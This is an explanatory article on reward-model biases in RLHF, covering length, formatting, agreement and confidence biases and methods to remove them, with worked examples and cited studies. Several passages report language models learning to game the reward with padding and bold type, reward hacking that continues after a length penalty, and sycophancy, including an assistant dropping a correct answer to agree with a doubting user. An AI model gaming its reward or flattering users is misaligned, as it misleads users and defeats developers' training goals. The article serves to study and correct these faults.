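# Removing known biases from reward models: opposing penalties, statistical adjustment and debiased training data

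## What is a reward model bias, and how can one be removed?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI model has picked the better of two responses. They then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's answers. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is one of the standard steps in turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

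The developer wants the true reward, which is the actual quality of a response, but the reward model's score only approximates it. The model learns from a finite set of judgements, so it also learns to reward other properties that went together with quality in that set. If the better answers happened to be longer, the model will score long answers highly, even when the extra length is padding. A property that predicts the reward but does not itself make a response better is called a spurious feature, and a reward model bias is the extra score a response gets for having one.

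Developers who know of a bias can offset it with a penalty in the reward, estimate the bias and adjust for it, or retrain the reward model on data in which the feature behind the bias no longer predicts the label. Any of these corrections may fail by removing too little of the bias, removing real quality along with it, or leaving the language model free to exploit another feature.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

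Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, which gives a starting model, π_ref. The developer then samples pairs of answers from it, asks labellers to choose between them, and fits a reward model r to the choices. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

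P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring response a 55% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

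This formula depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either. A bias therefore matters when it changes the order of responses to the same prompt or the gaps between their scores, and measuring it with scores pooled across many prompts can be misleading.

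Next comes the optimisation. The policy π is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving. A large β means weak optimisation. The term is there because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it saw in training, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually run this step with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), but the exact solution has a simple form:

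π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

A reward model can also be used without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16, using natural logarithms.

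Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above around, so that the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula that last term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

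The policy now doubles as its own reward model. A skew in the pairs therefore reaches it just the same.

### Why a small tilt becomes a large one

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one of which flatters the user, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. Labellers pick the flattering one 55% of the time, which Bradley–Terry converts into a reward gap of about 0.2. At β = 1, the optimal policy would also flatter 55% of the time. But developers use much smaller values of β. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by a β of 0.05 gives an exponent of 4, so the odds of flattery rise to roughly 55 to 1 and the optimal policy flatters 98% of the time.

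This calculation is idealised, because real training stops short of the optimum and real answers differ in many ways that also earn reward. It still shows that the growth comes from the optimiser maximising a preference that is only mild in the labels.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in general, the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between the behaviour and exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). When optimisation is weak, this reduces to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, divided by β. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the starting model shows with probability p, the change also scales with p(1 − p), so a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows grows little. Because the exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight, a few flattering answers with very high scores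 can push the policy toward flattery even when the average flattering answer scores below the average honest one.

Best-of-N behaves similarly, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny bias decides between answers that are otherwise equal. In a two-outcome example from Beirami and colleagues, the starting model produces each outcome half the time, and best-of-N with four samples selects the higher-scoring one 15 times in 16.

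### The known biases

**Length.** *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares a ten-word answer on the benefits of exercise with a version four times as long, which mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol but has much the same content. A reward model with a length bias gives the longer version a higher score.

**Formatting.** A reward model can score the same three benefits higher in a numbered list than in a sentence. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that bold type, emojis, links and exclamation marks can also raise the reward.

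Reward models can be biased toward **agreement with the user**, known as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an exchange in which an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user doubts the answer. A reward model biased toward agreement would score that reversal above a reply that politely kept the correct answer.

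A reward model can be biased towards **expressed confidence**, scoring "The answer is Paris" above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris", though both give the same answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended either a high or a low confidence rating to identical responses. The reward models they tested consistently gave the version with the high rating a better score, even when labellers had rejected the response.

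Most of these demonstrations used older models, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still finds biases of length, confidence and agreement in current reward models. Some of these models now penalise length, which older ones rewarded.

### How a bias gets in

Bias usually starts with a modest skew in the labels. In WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Some of that preference is fair, since a longer answer can hold more information. But when they trained a reward model on these pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt, and PPO against it raised the average output from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. The figures are dated, since they come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but this is still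 the standard account of how a skew in the labels leads to a biased reward model and then to longer outputs.

The same experiments offer a possible explanation for how 55.7% became 0.72. On most training pairs, the reward model's two scores stayed close together. Where they moved far apart, the longer answer tended to get the higher score, whether or not the labeller had preferred it. Length is easier to detect than quality, so a few easy pairs can have an outsized effect on what the model learns.

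A reward model can learn a formatting bias from even less biased data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model that was close to neutral: it scored a listed version above the otherwise identical plain one 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that rate rose to 77.5%. Natural data can be more skewed. In a sample from a widely used training collection, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models favored such features more than people did. On pairs rewritten to differ in one feature, the correlation between the feature and the models' choices averaged +0.36 across five features, compared with −0.12 for human choices.

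The evidence for a bias towards agreement is less clear. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker judgements, in terms of 23 features, and then predicted the human choice from those descriptions. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later asked, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, whether labellers reward undeserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, labellers preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Much of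 the gap came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the claim that people simply like flattery, but a reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may still learn to reward agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim. Agreement can feel kinder, or the labellers may believe the claim themselves. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though this is a conjecture.

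Replacing human annotators with an AI judge does not solve the problem, because AI judges have biases too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge prefers bold type and lists more strongly than humans do, and that it also prefers emojis and links, which humans do not particularly favour. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the judge's written instructions can also introduce bias. If a rubric includes empathy or social harmony as qualities to value, the judge can end up rewarding validation.

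Training then optimises the policy for whatever the reward model has learned to reward. Adding bold type is much easier than making an answer more accurate, so when both raise the reward, the policy tends to learn to add bold type first.

### Four ways to take a bias out

Write φ(x, y) for the unwanted feature: the number of tokens, say, or 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. As a rough picture, suppose the learned reward splits into

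r = q + bφ + cψ

where q tracks true quality, b is the size of the known bias, and ψ is some other spurious feature that nobody is watching. The developer sees r and can measure φ, but sees neither q nor b. If the corrected reward still pays for φ, the result is under-correction. If the correction cuts into q or reverses the sign of b, so that true reward falls, it is over-correction. And if the policy simply turns to ψ, with no gain in true reward or a loss, it is what Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call bias substitution.

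**Subtract a penalty.** The developer picks a number λ and trains on

r′ = r − λφ

The subtracted term is a counter-reward. For instance, Lamparth and colleagues subtract λ for every 100 tokens. Subtracting λφ from the reward multiplies the probability of each response in the optimal policy by exp(−λφ/β), so the same λ has a larger effect when β is small. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty only where the user's claim is false, which requires detecting both the agreement and the falsehood.

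**Subtract a fitted function.** Instead of choosing λ, the developer estimates how the reward varies with the feature on a fixed set of responses, the audit set, and keeps what is left over:

r′ = r − f(φ)

This is called residualising. If f is a straight line, f(φ) = gφ, then g is an ordinary regression coefficient, and the corrected reward has no linear dependence on φ within the audit set, though it may on other responses. Fein and colleagues use a variant in which they measure the feature from the reward model's internal state. They average the network's final internal state over responses with the feature and over responses without it, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. They then remove the component along that direction from each response's internal state before the model computes a score. The score is usually a linear function of the internal state, in which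 case this is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of that component from the score.

**Build a reward model that learns the two separately.** Here the developer trains two parts together on the ordinary labels,

r = r_quality + r_φ

and throws r_φ away before optimising the policy. Shen and colleagues pair a 7-billion-parameter network with one of 560 million. The small network gets a higher learning rate and noisy input, which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. The hope is that the small network soaks up the length signal, so the large one has no need to.

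**Retraining on changed data** keeps the loss formula and changes the preference pairs until φ no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues discard pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer response wins as often as it loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs instead. They rewrite a rejected response so that it shows the bias, and label it as the loser again. Leng and colleagues add pairs that train the reward model to score high confidence above low on responses that labellers chose, and low above high on responses that labellers rejected. The reward still depends on confidence, but high confidence should raise it only for good responses.

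Any of these corrections can also change the overall spread of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant c, with β fixed, is the same as dividing β by c. A correction that shrinks the rewards therefore also weakens the optimisation, and a policy may come out less biased partly because it has changed less during training.

With DPO there is no separate score to subtract anything from. The correction has to go into the loss or into the pairs.

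## How much of the correlation is bias?

Each of these corrections should remove only the part of the reward's correlation with length or agreement that quality does not explain. Reducing the correlation to zero usually removes too much. A longer answer to a medical question may be better because it mentions a side effect that the shorter one leaves out. When a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the right response is to agree. Even a perfect reward model's scores would therefore correlate somewhat with both features.

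Suppose users are right in 70% of the prompts in an audit set, and a flawless reward model gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Agreeing scores 1 more than disagreeing in 70% of prompts and 1 less in the other 30%, so it scores 0.4 more on average. A developer who mistook this for bias might subtract 0.4 from every agreeing response. That would cut the margin for confirming a true statement from 1 to 0.6 and raise the margin for correcting a false one from 1 to 1.4. If the reward model were noisy, the smaller margin would mean that responses contradicting a correct user outscored agreeing ones more often.

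Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the human preference rate as the target instead of zero. Before retraining, their reward models chose the list version of an answer about as often as people did, and chose the flattering version less often than people did. Retraining still lowered both preferences. Disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These shifts may be partly noise, because people judged only 100 pairs per feature, but they are in the direction expected from over-correction.

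### Shared causes and pathways

A feature can predict a label for two quite different reasons, as Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain with examples from text classification. In a set of film reviews, the word "Titanic" may predict a positive verdict because search engines tend to return positive reviews of famous films:

"Titanic" ← how the reviews were collected → positive verdict

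Here the word and the verdict only share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder. Replacing the title with another one leaves the verdict unchanged. The word "not" is different, because deleting it often reverses what the review says. Length can work in a similar way when a fuller answer needs more words:

more information → longer answer → higher quality

A variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator. The second arrow is shorthand, since readers benefit from the information rather than the word count, but a writer can rarely add information without adding words.

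If a feature only shares a cause with quality, changing that feature alone should not change the score. A developer can remove the reward model's reliance on it without losing any real signal, although some correlation may remain because the shared cause is still there. However, adjusting for a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect, loses signal. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. X raises Y by 0.35 directly and by another 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 through Z, for a total of 0.48. An analysis that holds Z fixed finds only 0.35. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias. Similarly, a developer who compares answers as if they were all equally long gives no credit for quality that came with the extra length.

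Joshi and colleagues tested the difference between irrelevant features and features a task needs, using classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Debiasing methods worked for an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks the researchers had planted in the data. Performance fell significantly when they removed a feature the task needs from the model's internal representation. The classifiers were small models from before 2022, not reward models, but the reasoning does not depend on model size.

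Length in real responses fits both diagrams. Lamparth and colleagues say that it contributes to quality directly, through comprehensiveness, and indirectly, through hedging, flattery and the wordiness of a model that is unsure of its answer. They also point out that a regression coefficient measures association, so subtracting it does not isolate the causal effect of length.

### A worked example

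Let L be the length of a response, on a scale where the audit set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that true quality is

q = 0.3L + u

where u stands for everything else that makes an answer good and has no correlation with L. Labellers like length somewhat more than it deserves, and the reward model learns their preferences exactly. This adds a bias of 0.2L:

r = q + 0.2L = 0.5L + u

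A regression of r on L gives a slope of 0.5. In each of two example pairs of answers, one answer is two standard deviations longer than the other. The shorter answer is better in other respects by 0.4 in the first pair and by 0.7 in the second. The table shows the longer answer's lead, which is negative where the shorter one is ahead.

| Score | Slope on length | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
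| True quality | 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Uncorrected reward | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Reward − 0.1L | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Reward − 0.2L | 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Reward − 0.5L | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Subtracting 0.5L removes the whole slope, including the legitimate 0.3L, and ranks the worse answer first in the first pair. Subtracting 0.1L removes too little, so the longer answer still scores higher in the second pair, where it should score lower. Subtracting 0.2L is correct, but it leaves a slope of 0.3, so a developer checking for a slope of zero would reject it.

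The 0.2 can't be recovered from the comparisons, because under Bradley–Terry they determine only the total of 0.5, not how much of it is bias. Labellers would make the same choices whether they were unbiased and length deserved the full 0.5, or length deserved nothing and they overvalued it by 0.5. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that preference data may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one, whatever the sample size.

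Comparing a reward model with its labels can reveal any bias that the model adds. If the labels implied a slope of 0.5 and the reward model had a slope of 0.8, the extra 0.3 would be bias added by the model. This comparison can't show how much of the labellers' preference was justified.

The example also uses one slope for every prompt, although a request for an essay justifies more length than a yes-or-no question. It treats the deserved 0.3 as fixed, but that value depends on how the answers in the audit set came to be long. If a policy learns to pad, extra length stops carrying information and the deserved part shrinks towards zero.

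The same question arises with current models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between the length of a response and the sycophancy score that AI judges gave it, over 1,200 responses. For prompts in which the user appeals to authority, it was 0.55. The judges may have been biased by length, or the longer responses may really have contained more flattery, since praise adds length. For prompts that invite the model to validate the user's ego, the correlation reversed to −0.16, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. This is evidence that the judges did not simply score longer text higher, but it does not show how much of the correlation in other categories is due to bias.

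### Separating information from length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of a response's length from the effect of the information it contains. They treat the quality that a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as its entropy given the instruction, so repeating a paragraph makes a response longer without increasing its information mass.

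Their main experiments used GPT-4 and the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 wrote the answers, supplied the baseline and acted as judge, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. The researchers first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. When they pasted the same answer three times, its win rate fell below 50% even though its length tripled. Answers that were illogical, biased or full of unrelated detail also won less than half the time. The researchers then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8%.

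The copy-and-paste result rules out a judge that only counts words. But the decomposition does not separate the 0.3 from the 0.2, because entropy measures information whether or not the user needed it. A judge that overvalued detail would produce the same pattern. Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten reward models, and all ten ranked detailed above ordinary and ordinary above concise, with average scores of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16. They call this length bias, although by their own account some of it could be a fair reward for information. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are dated.

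Human evaluators in the same study had similar preferences, choosing the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. These results provide a useful test of the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. The paper describes length both as an "undesirable mediator" and as a confounder. The distinction matters because removing the effect of a mediator can remove quality too.

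On Hu and colleagues' answers, length control raised the win rate of the concise version from 16.0% to 35.2% and lowered that of the detailed version from 65.8% to 54.1%. Both changes moved the figures further from the human ones. If the human judgements are right, the adjustment removed credit for real quality, but people may overvalue length too. Dubois and colleagues, however, found that across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with the public votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Both results could hold. When one model follows a request for more detail, its extra words may mostly add content, while some of the differences between models may come from developers tuning for a judge that favours long answers.

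Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. Matching the references this way reduced the gap in human win rate between the detailed and concise versions from 51 points to 26. Roughly half of the human preference therefore seems to have been associated with length, but the experiment does not show how much of that half was deserved.

### Can an algorithm find the split?

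*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, generate each prompt and response. It proves that, under certain conditions, a developer can recover the non-spurious variables. A reward model that is given only those variables cannot use the bias.

Their first theorem applies when the developer can measure a stand-in for the bias, such as the number of tokens. It requires that the text determine the hidden variables uniquely, and that the stand-in affect the spurious variables strongly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities for at least two values of the stand-in. Under these conditions, the data determine the non-spurious variables up to an invertible transformation, which preserves all of their information.

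The problem is that Ng and colleagues count a variable as non-spurious only if it is statistically independent of the stand-in. In the worked example, the information that makes an answer both longer and better is not independent of length, so the method would classify it as spurious and discard the legitimate 0.3L along with the bias. The theorem is sound, but it solves the problem only for features like "Titanic", not for features like length that are legitimately correlated with quality.

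The second theorem needs no stand-in but uses several labellers, each of whom judges by a linear combination of some of the hidden variables. If the variables and the labellers' weights vary enough, the data determine the variables that influence every labeller. These are the non-spurious variables if every labeller responds to every real component of quality and no spurious variable influences all of them. The first condition fails if one labeller cannot check the mathematics in an answer. The second fails if every labeller slightly overrates long answers. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all labellers would be indistinguishable from a real component of quality.

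Their experiments cover only the first case. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. For sycophancy, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into training responses so that the phrase correlated with correctness, then weakened the correlation in the test data. At the worst setting, their reward model chose the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 49% for random scores. The gain is real, but it comes from small models and an artificial phrase that adds nothing to the answer, the kind of feature the theorem handles best.

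### What outside information can settle

In **edited pairs**, the two answers differ in only one feature. Padding an answer without adding information should not raise its true quality, so any rise in the reward is bias. In the worked example, padding by one standard deviation raises the reward by 0.2 if the reward model measures information separately from length. If the model uses length as a rough guide to information, padding could raise the reward by as much as 0.5, and no single amount subtracted for length would then be right for both padded and informative answers.

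Editing a response to change one feature can also change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they had asked it to change something else. They therefore rewrite each response twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, so that both have corrected spelling. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature. Across several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That conclusion is probably too strong for reward models in general, given the biases that Fein and colleagues still found in 2026, but the results show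 how misleading the raw correlation can be.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) edits answers in two ways, changing either the length but not the meaning, or the content but not the length. If shortening or padding an answer reverses the reward model's choice in more than half of the variants, the method flags the original choice as length-biased. It assumes that an editor can change length and content separately, and that any preference between equally long answers reflects content. The second assumption is doubtful, because answers of the same length can differ in formatting or in how confident they sound.

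Questions with verified answers are most useful for measuring how much of the reward for agreement is bias. A developer can measure the reward for agreeing with true claims and with false claims separately, and only a preference for agreeing with false ones is clearly bias. The developer can also use these questions to check whether longer answers are more often correct, but not whether an essay's length was justified.

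**Expert labels** cover a wider range of prompts. Experts compare a sample of responses, and a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to their choices. If that fit gives a slope of 0.3, the reward model's slope of 0.5 contains a bias of 0.2. The two fits must be on the same scale, since less consistent choices shrink every fitted score. The experts must also agree on what quality is, or the deserved slope will depend on which experts the developer asks. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. The reliability of a single rater was 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks.

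## What does subtracting a penalty do?

Developers usually test penalties on length first because a program can count tokens exactly, whereas penalizing flattery requires a second model to detect it. They measure how the reward r varies with length, choose a penalty λ per token, train the policy on r − λ × length, and check whether answers get shorter without getting worse.

The measurement matters because a length penalty would worsen the bias of reward models that already penalize long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some current models do this.

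### How λ moves the policy

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The reward rises by b per token, all of it bias, and everything else that earns reward is unrelated to length. Lamparth and colleagues use the closed-form solution for this kind of case: the optimal policy keeps the same spread of lengths, and only the mean moves. With a penalty λ, the move is

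change in mean length = (b − λ) · s² / β

With s = 50 tokens, β = 0.05, a bias of 0.2 per 100 tokens and no penalty, the optimal policy's answers are on average 100 tokens longer than the starting model's. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens cuts the increase to 50 tokens, and a penalty of 0.2 removes it. At 0.3, answers are on average 50 tokens shorter than the starting model's.

Doubling β to 0.1 halves all of these changes. The penalty that cancels the bias is still 0.2, but an error in choosing it shifts the length half as much. A badly chosen λ therefore does the most harm when optimisation is strong.

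The right value of λ depends on the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, a bias of 0.2 per 100 tokens becomes 0.4, and a penalty of 0.2 removes only half of it. A developer therefore can't reuse λ from another reward model without checking that both models' scores have the same spread. Real response lengths don't follow a normal distribution, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

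### Choosing λ

Singhal and colleagues tie the penalty to the reward's spread. They train on

r′ = r + (1 − length/N) · s_r

where s_r is a running average of the reward's standard deviation within a batch, and N is a fixed length close to the starting model's average. They used 50, 100 or 200 tokens, depending on the dataset. An answer of N tokens keeps its score, and every further N tokens cost one standard deviation of reward. This makes λ equal to s_r/N per token, so it rises and falls with the reward's scale.

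*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the standard deviation of reward alone is not enough, because removing the correlation also requires the covariance between reward and length. In a regression of reward on length, the slope is their correlation times s_r, divided by the standard deviation of length. The formula above matches that slope only if N equals the standard deviation of length divided by the correlation. The covariance also changes during training as the policy writes different answers. Chen and colleagues therefore make λ a constant and tune it by hand.

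Tuning a penalty by hand requires a way to recognise a good value. Win rates alone can mislead, because AI judges often favour longer answers and may mark a policy down when a length penalty has worked. Chen and colleagues instead train many policies with different settings, plot each one's win score against its average length, and compare the best scores at each length. By this test, a length penalty beat the uncorrected reward with both reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, but their redesigned reward model did better still. Developers also need to check more than length and win rate, since in one experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened the answers but made the policy overconfident.

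### Where a single slope goes wrong

A constant λ is correct only if each extra token earns the same undeserved reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias rose steeply with length for short answers and levelled off for long ones, in some cases declining slightly at the greatest lengths.

A constant λ can't fully correct a length bias that levels off. Suppose the bias adds 0.5 points per 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and nothing after that. Setting λ to 0.5 per 100 tokens removes the bias among answers of up to 200 tokens, but it also lowers a 600-token answer by 2 points relative to a 200-token one, although the bias gave the longer answer no advantage. Halving λ reduces that error to 1 point but leaves half the bias among the short answers.

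The penalty also doesn't adjust to how much length a prompt calls for. Suppose λ is 0.2 per 100 tokens. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, a 30-token reply loses about 0.06 relative to "Canberra". If another user asks for a thorough essay, a 900-token essay loses 0.6 relative to a 600-token one, about ten times as much, even though this user wanted length.

### Penalties in chat training

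In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested their penalty on three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic preference labels (RLCD). They compared it with three other changes to PPO. One rescales the reward by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. Another triples the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. The third replaces overlong answers, so the policy never learns from them. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against plain PPO, according to a panel of AI judges.

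| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Plain PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Tripled KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. The penalty worked on only one of the three datasets, where it removed most of the growth in length and kept about half of the gain in win rate over the starting model. Singhal and colleagues also tried variants, such as a penalty that applies only past a threshold, and saw similar failures. Stricter versions generally made training harder.

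One likely reason is that the policy had few ways to raise its reward from these models other than writing longer answers. On WebGPT, only 2% of PPO's reward gain remained when answers were compared within narrow bands of length, so a length penalty cancelled nearly everything the policy had been learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the gain on Stack was unrelated to length and the penalty failed there too. A penalty of one standard deviation per N tokens may have been too large.

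The rescaled reward contains no length term, yet it shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128. If the standard deviation was above 1, dividing the reward by it has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β. That would explain why this run's average reward (−0.05) was so close to that of the run with β tripled (−0.06), while plain PPO reached 0.25. The shorter answers may therefore reflect weaker optimisation.

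The win rates are also an imperfect measure of quality, because the judges seem to favour longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, almost as often as ordinary PPO did (58%). The penalised policy's 44% on RLCD may therefore partly reflect its shorter answers.

These results are dated. A more recent paper, *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of biased judges by using mathematics problems with known answers. It found that process reward models, which score each step of a solution, gave higher scores to steps padded without any change in meaning. It subtracted a fixed penalty per token and used the corrected scores to choose the best of 16 solutions. Across three language models, the chosen solutions were 6% to 14% shorter, and average accuracy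 changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that a mild penalty can remove padding with almost no loss of accuracy. But best-of-16 only selects among solutions the model has already written, so it optimizes against the reward much less than training does.

A length penalty can leave a reward model's other weaknesses open to exploitation during training. Lamparth and colleagues cite *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as a case where reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score without real quality, continued after a length penalty was applied. Miao and colleagues track a signal in the language model's final layer that they call energy loss. Across several models, it rose more in responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking than in normal ones. They argue that an excessive rise makes responses less relevant to the prompt, which a token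 count would not detect.

### A penalty inside DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, build the same penalty into DPO. They repeat the DPO derivation with r − λ|y| as the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens, and the usual loss gains one extra term:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] + λ(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

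When the preferred answer is longer, the extra term is positive and already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. With λ = 0.05 and answers that differ by ten tokens in length, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.38 if the preferred answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter, instead of the usual 0.5.

Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using the HH-RLHF dialogues and a set of human-judged summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets the preferred answers were about three or four tokens longer on average, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty kept lengths close to the starting model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

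The researchers considered this a good result, because GPT-4 is known to favour longer text and the penalised answers were much shorter. Lamparth and colleagues, however, list the paper among five that show true reward falling in at least one setting. If they mean the summaries, the evidence is weak, since the drop could be due to chance or the judge's own length bias.

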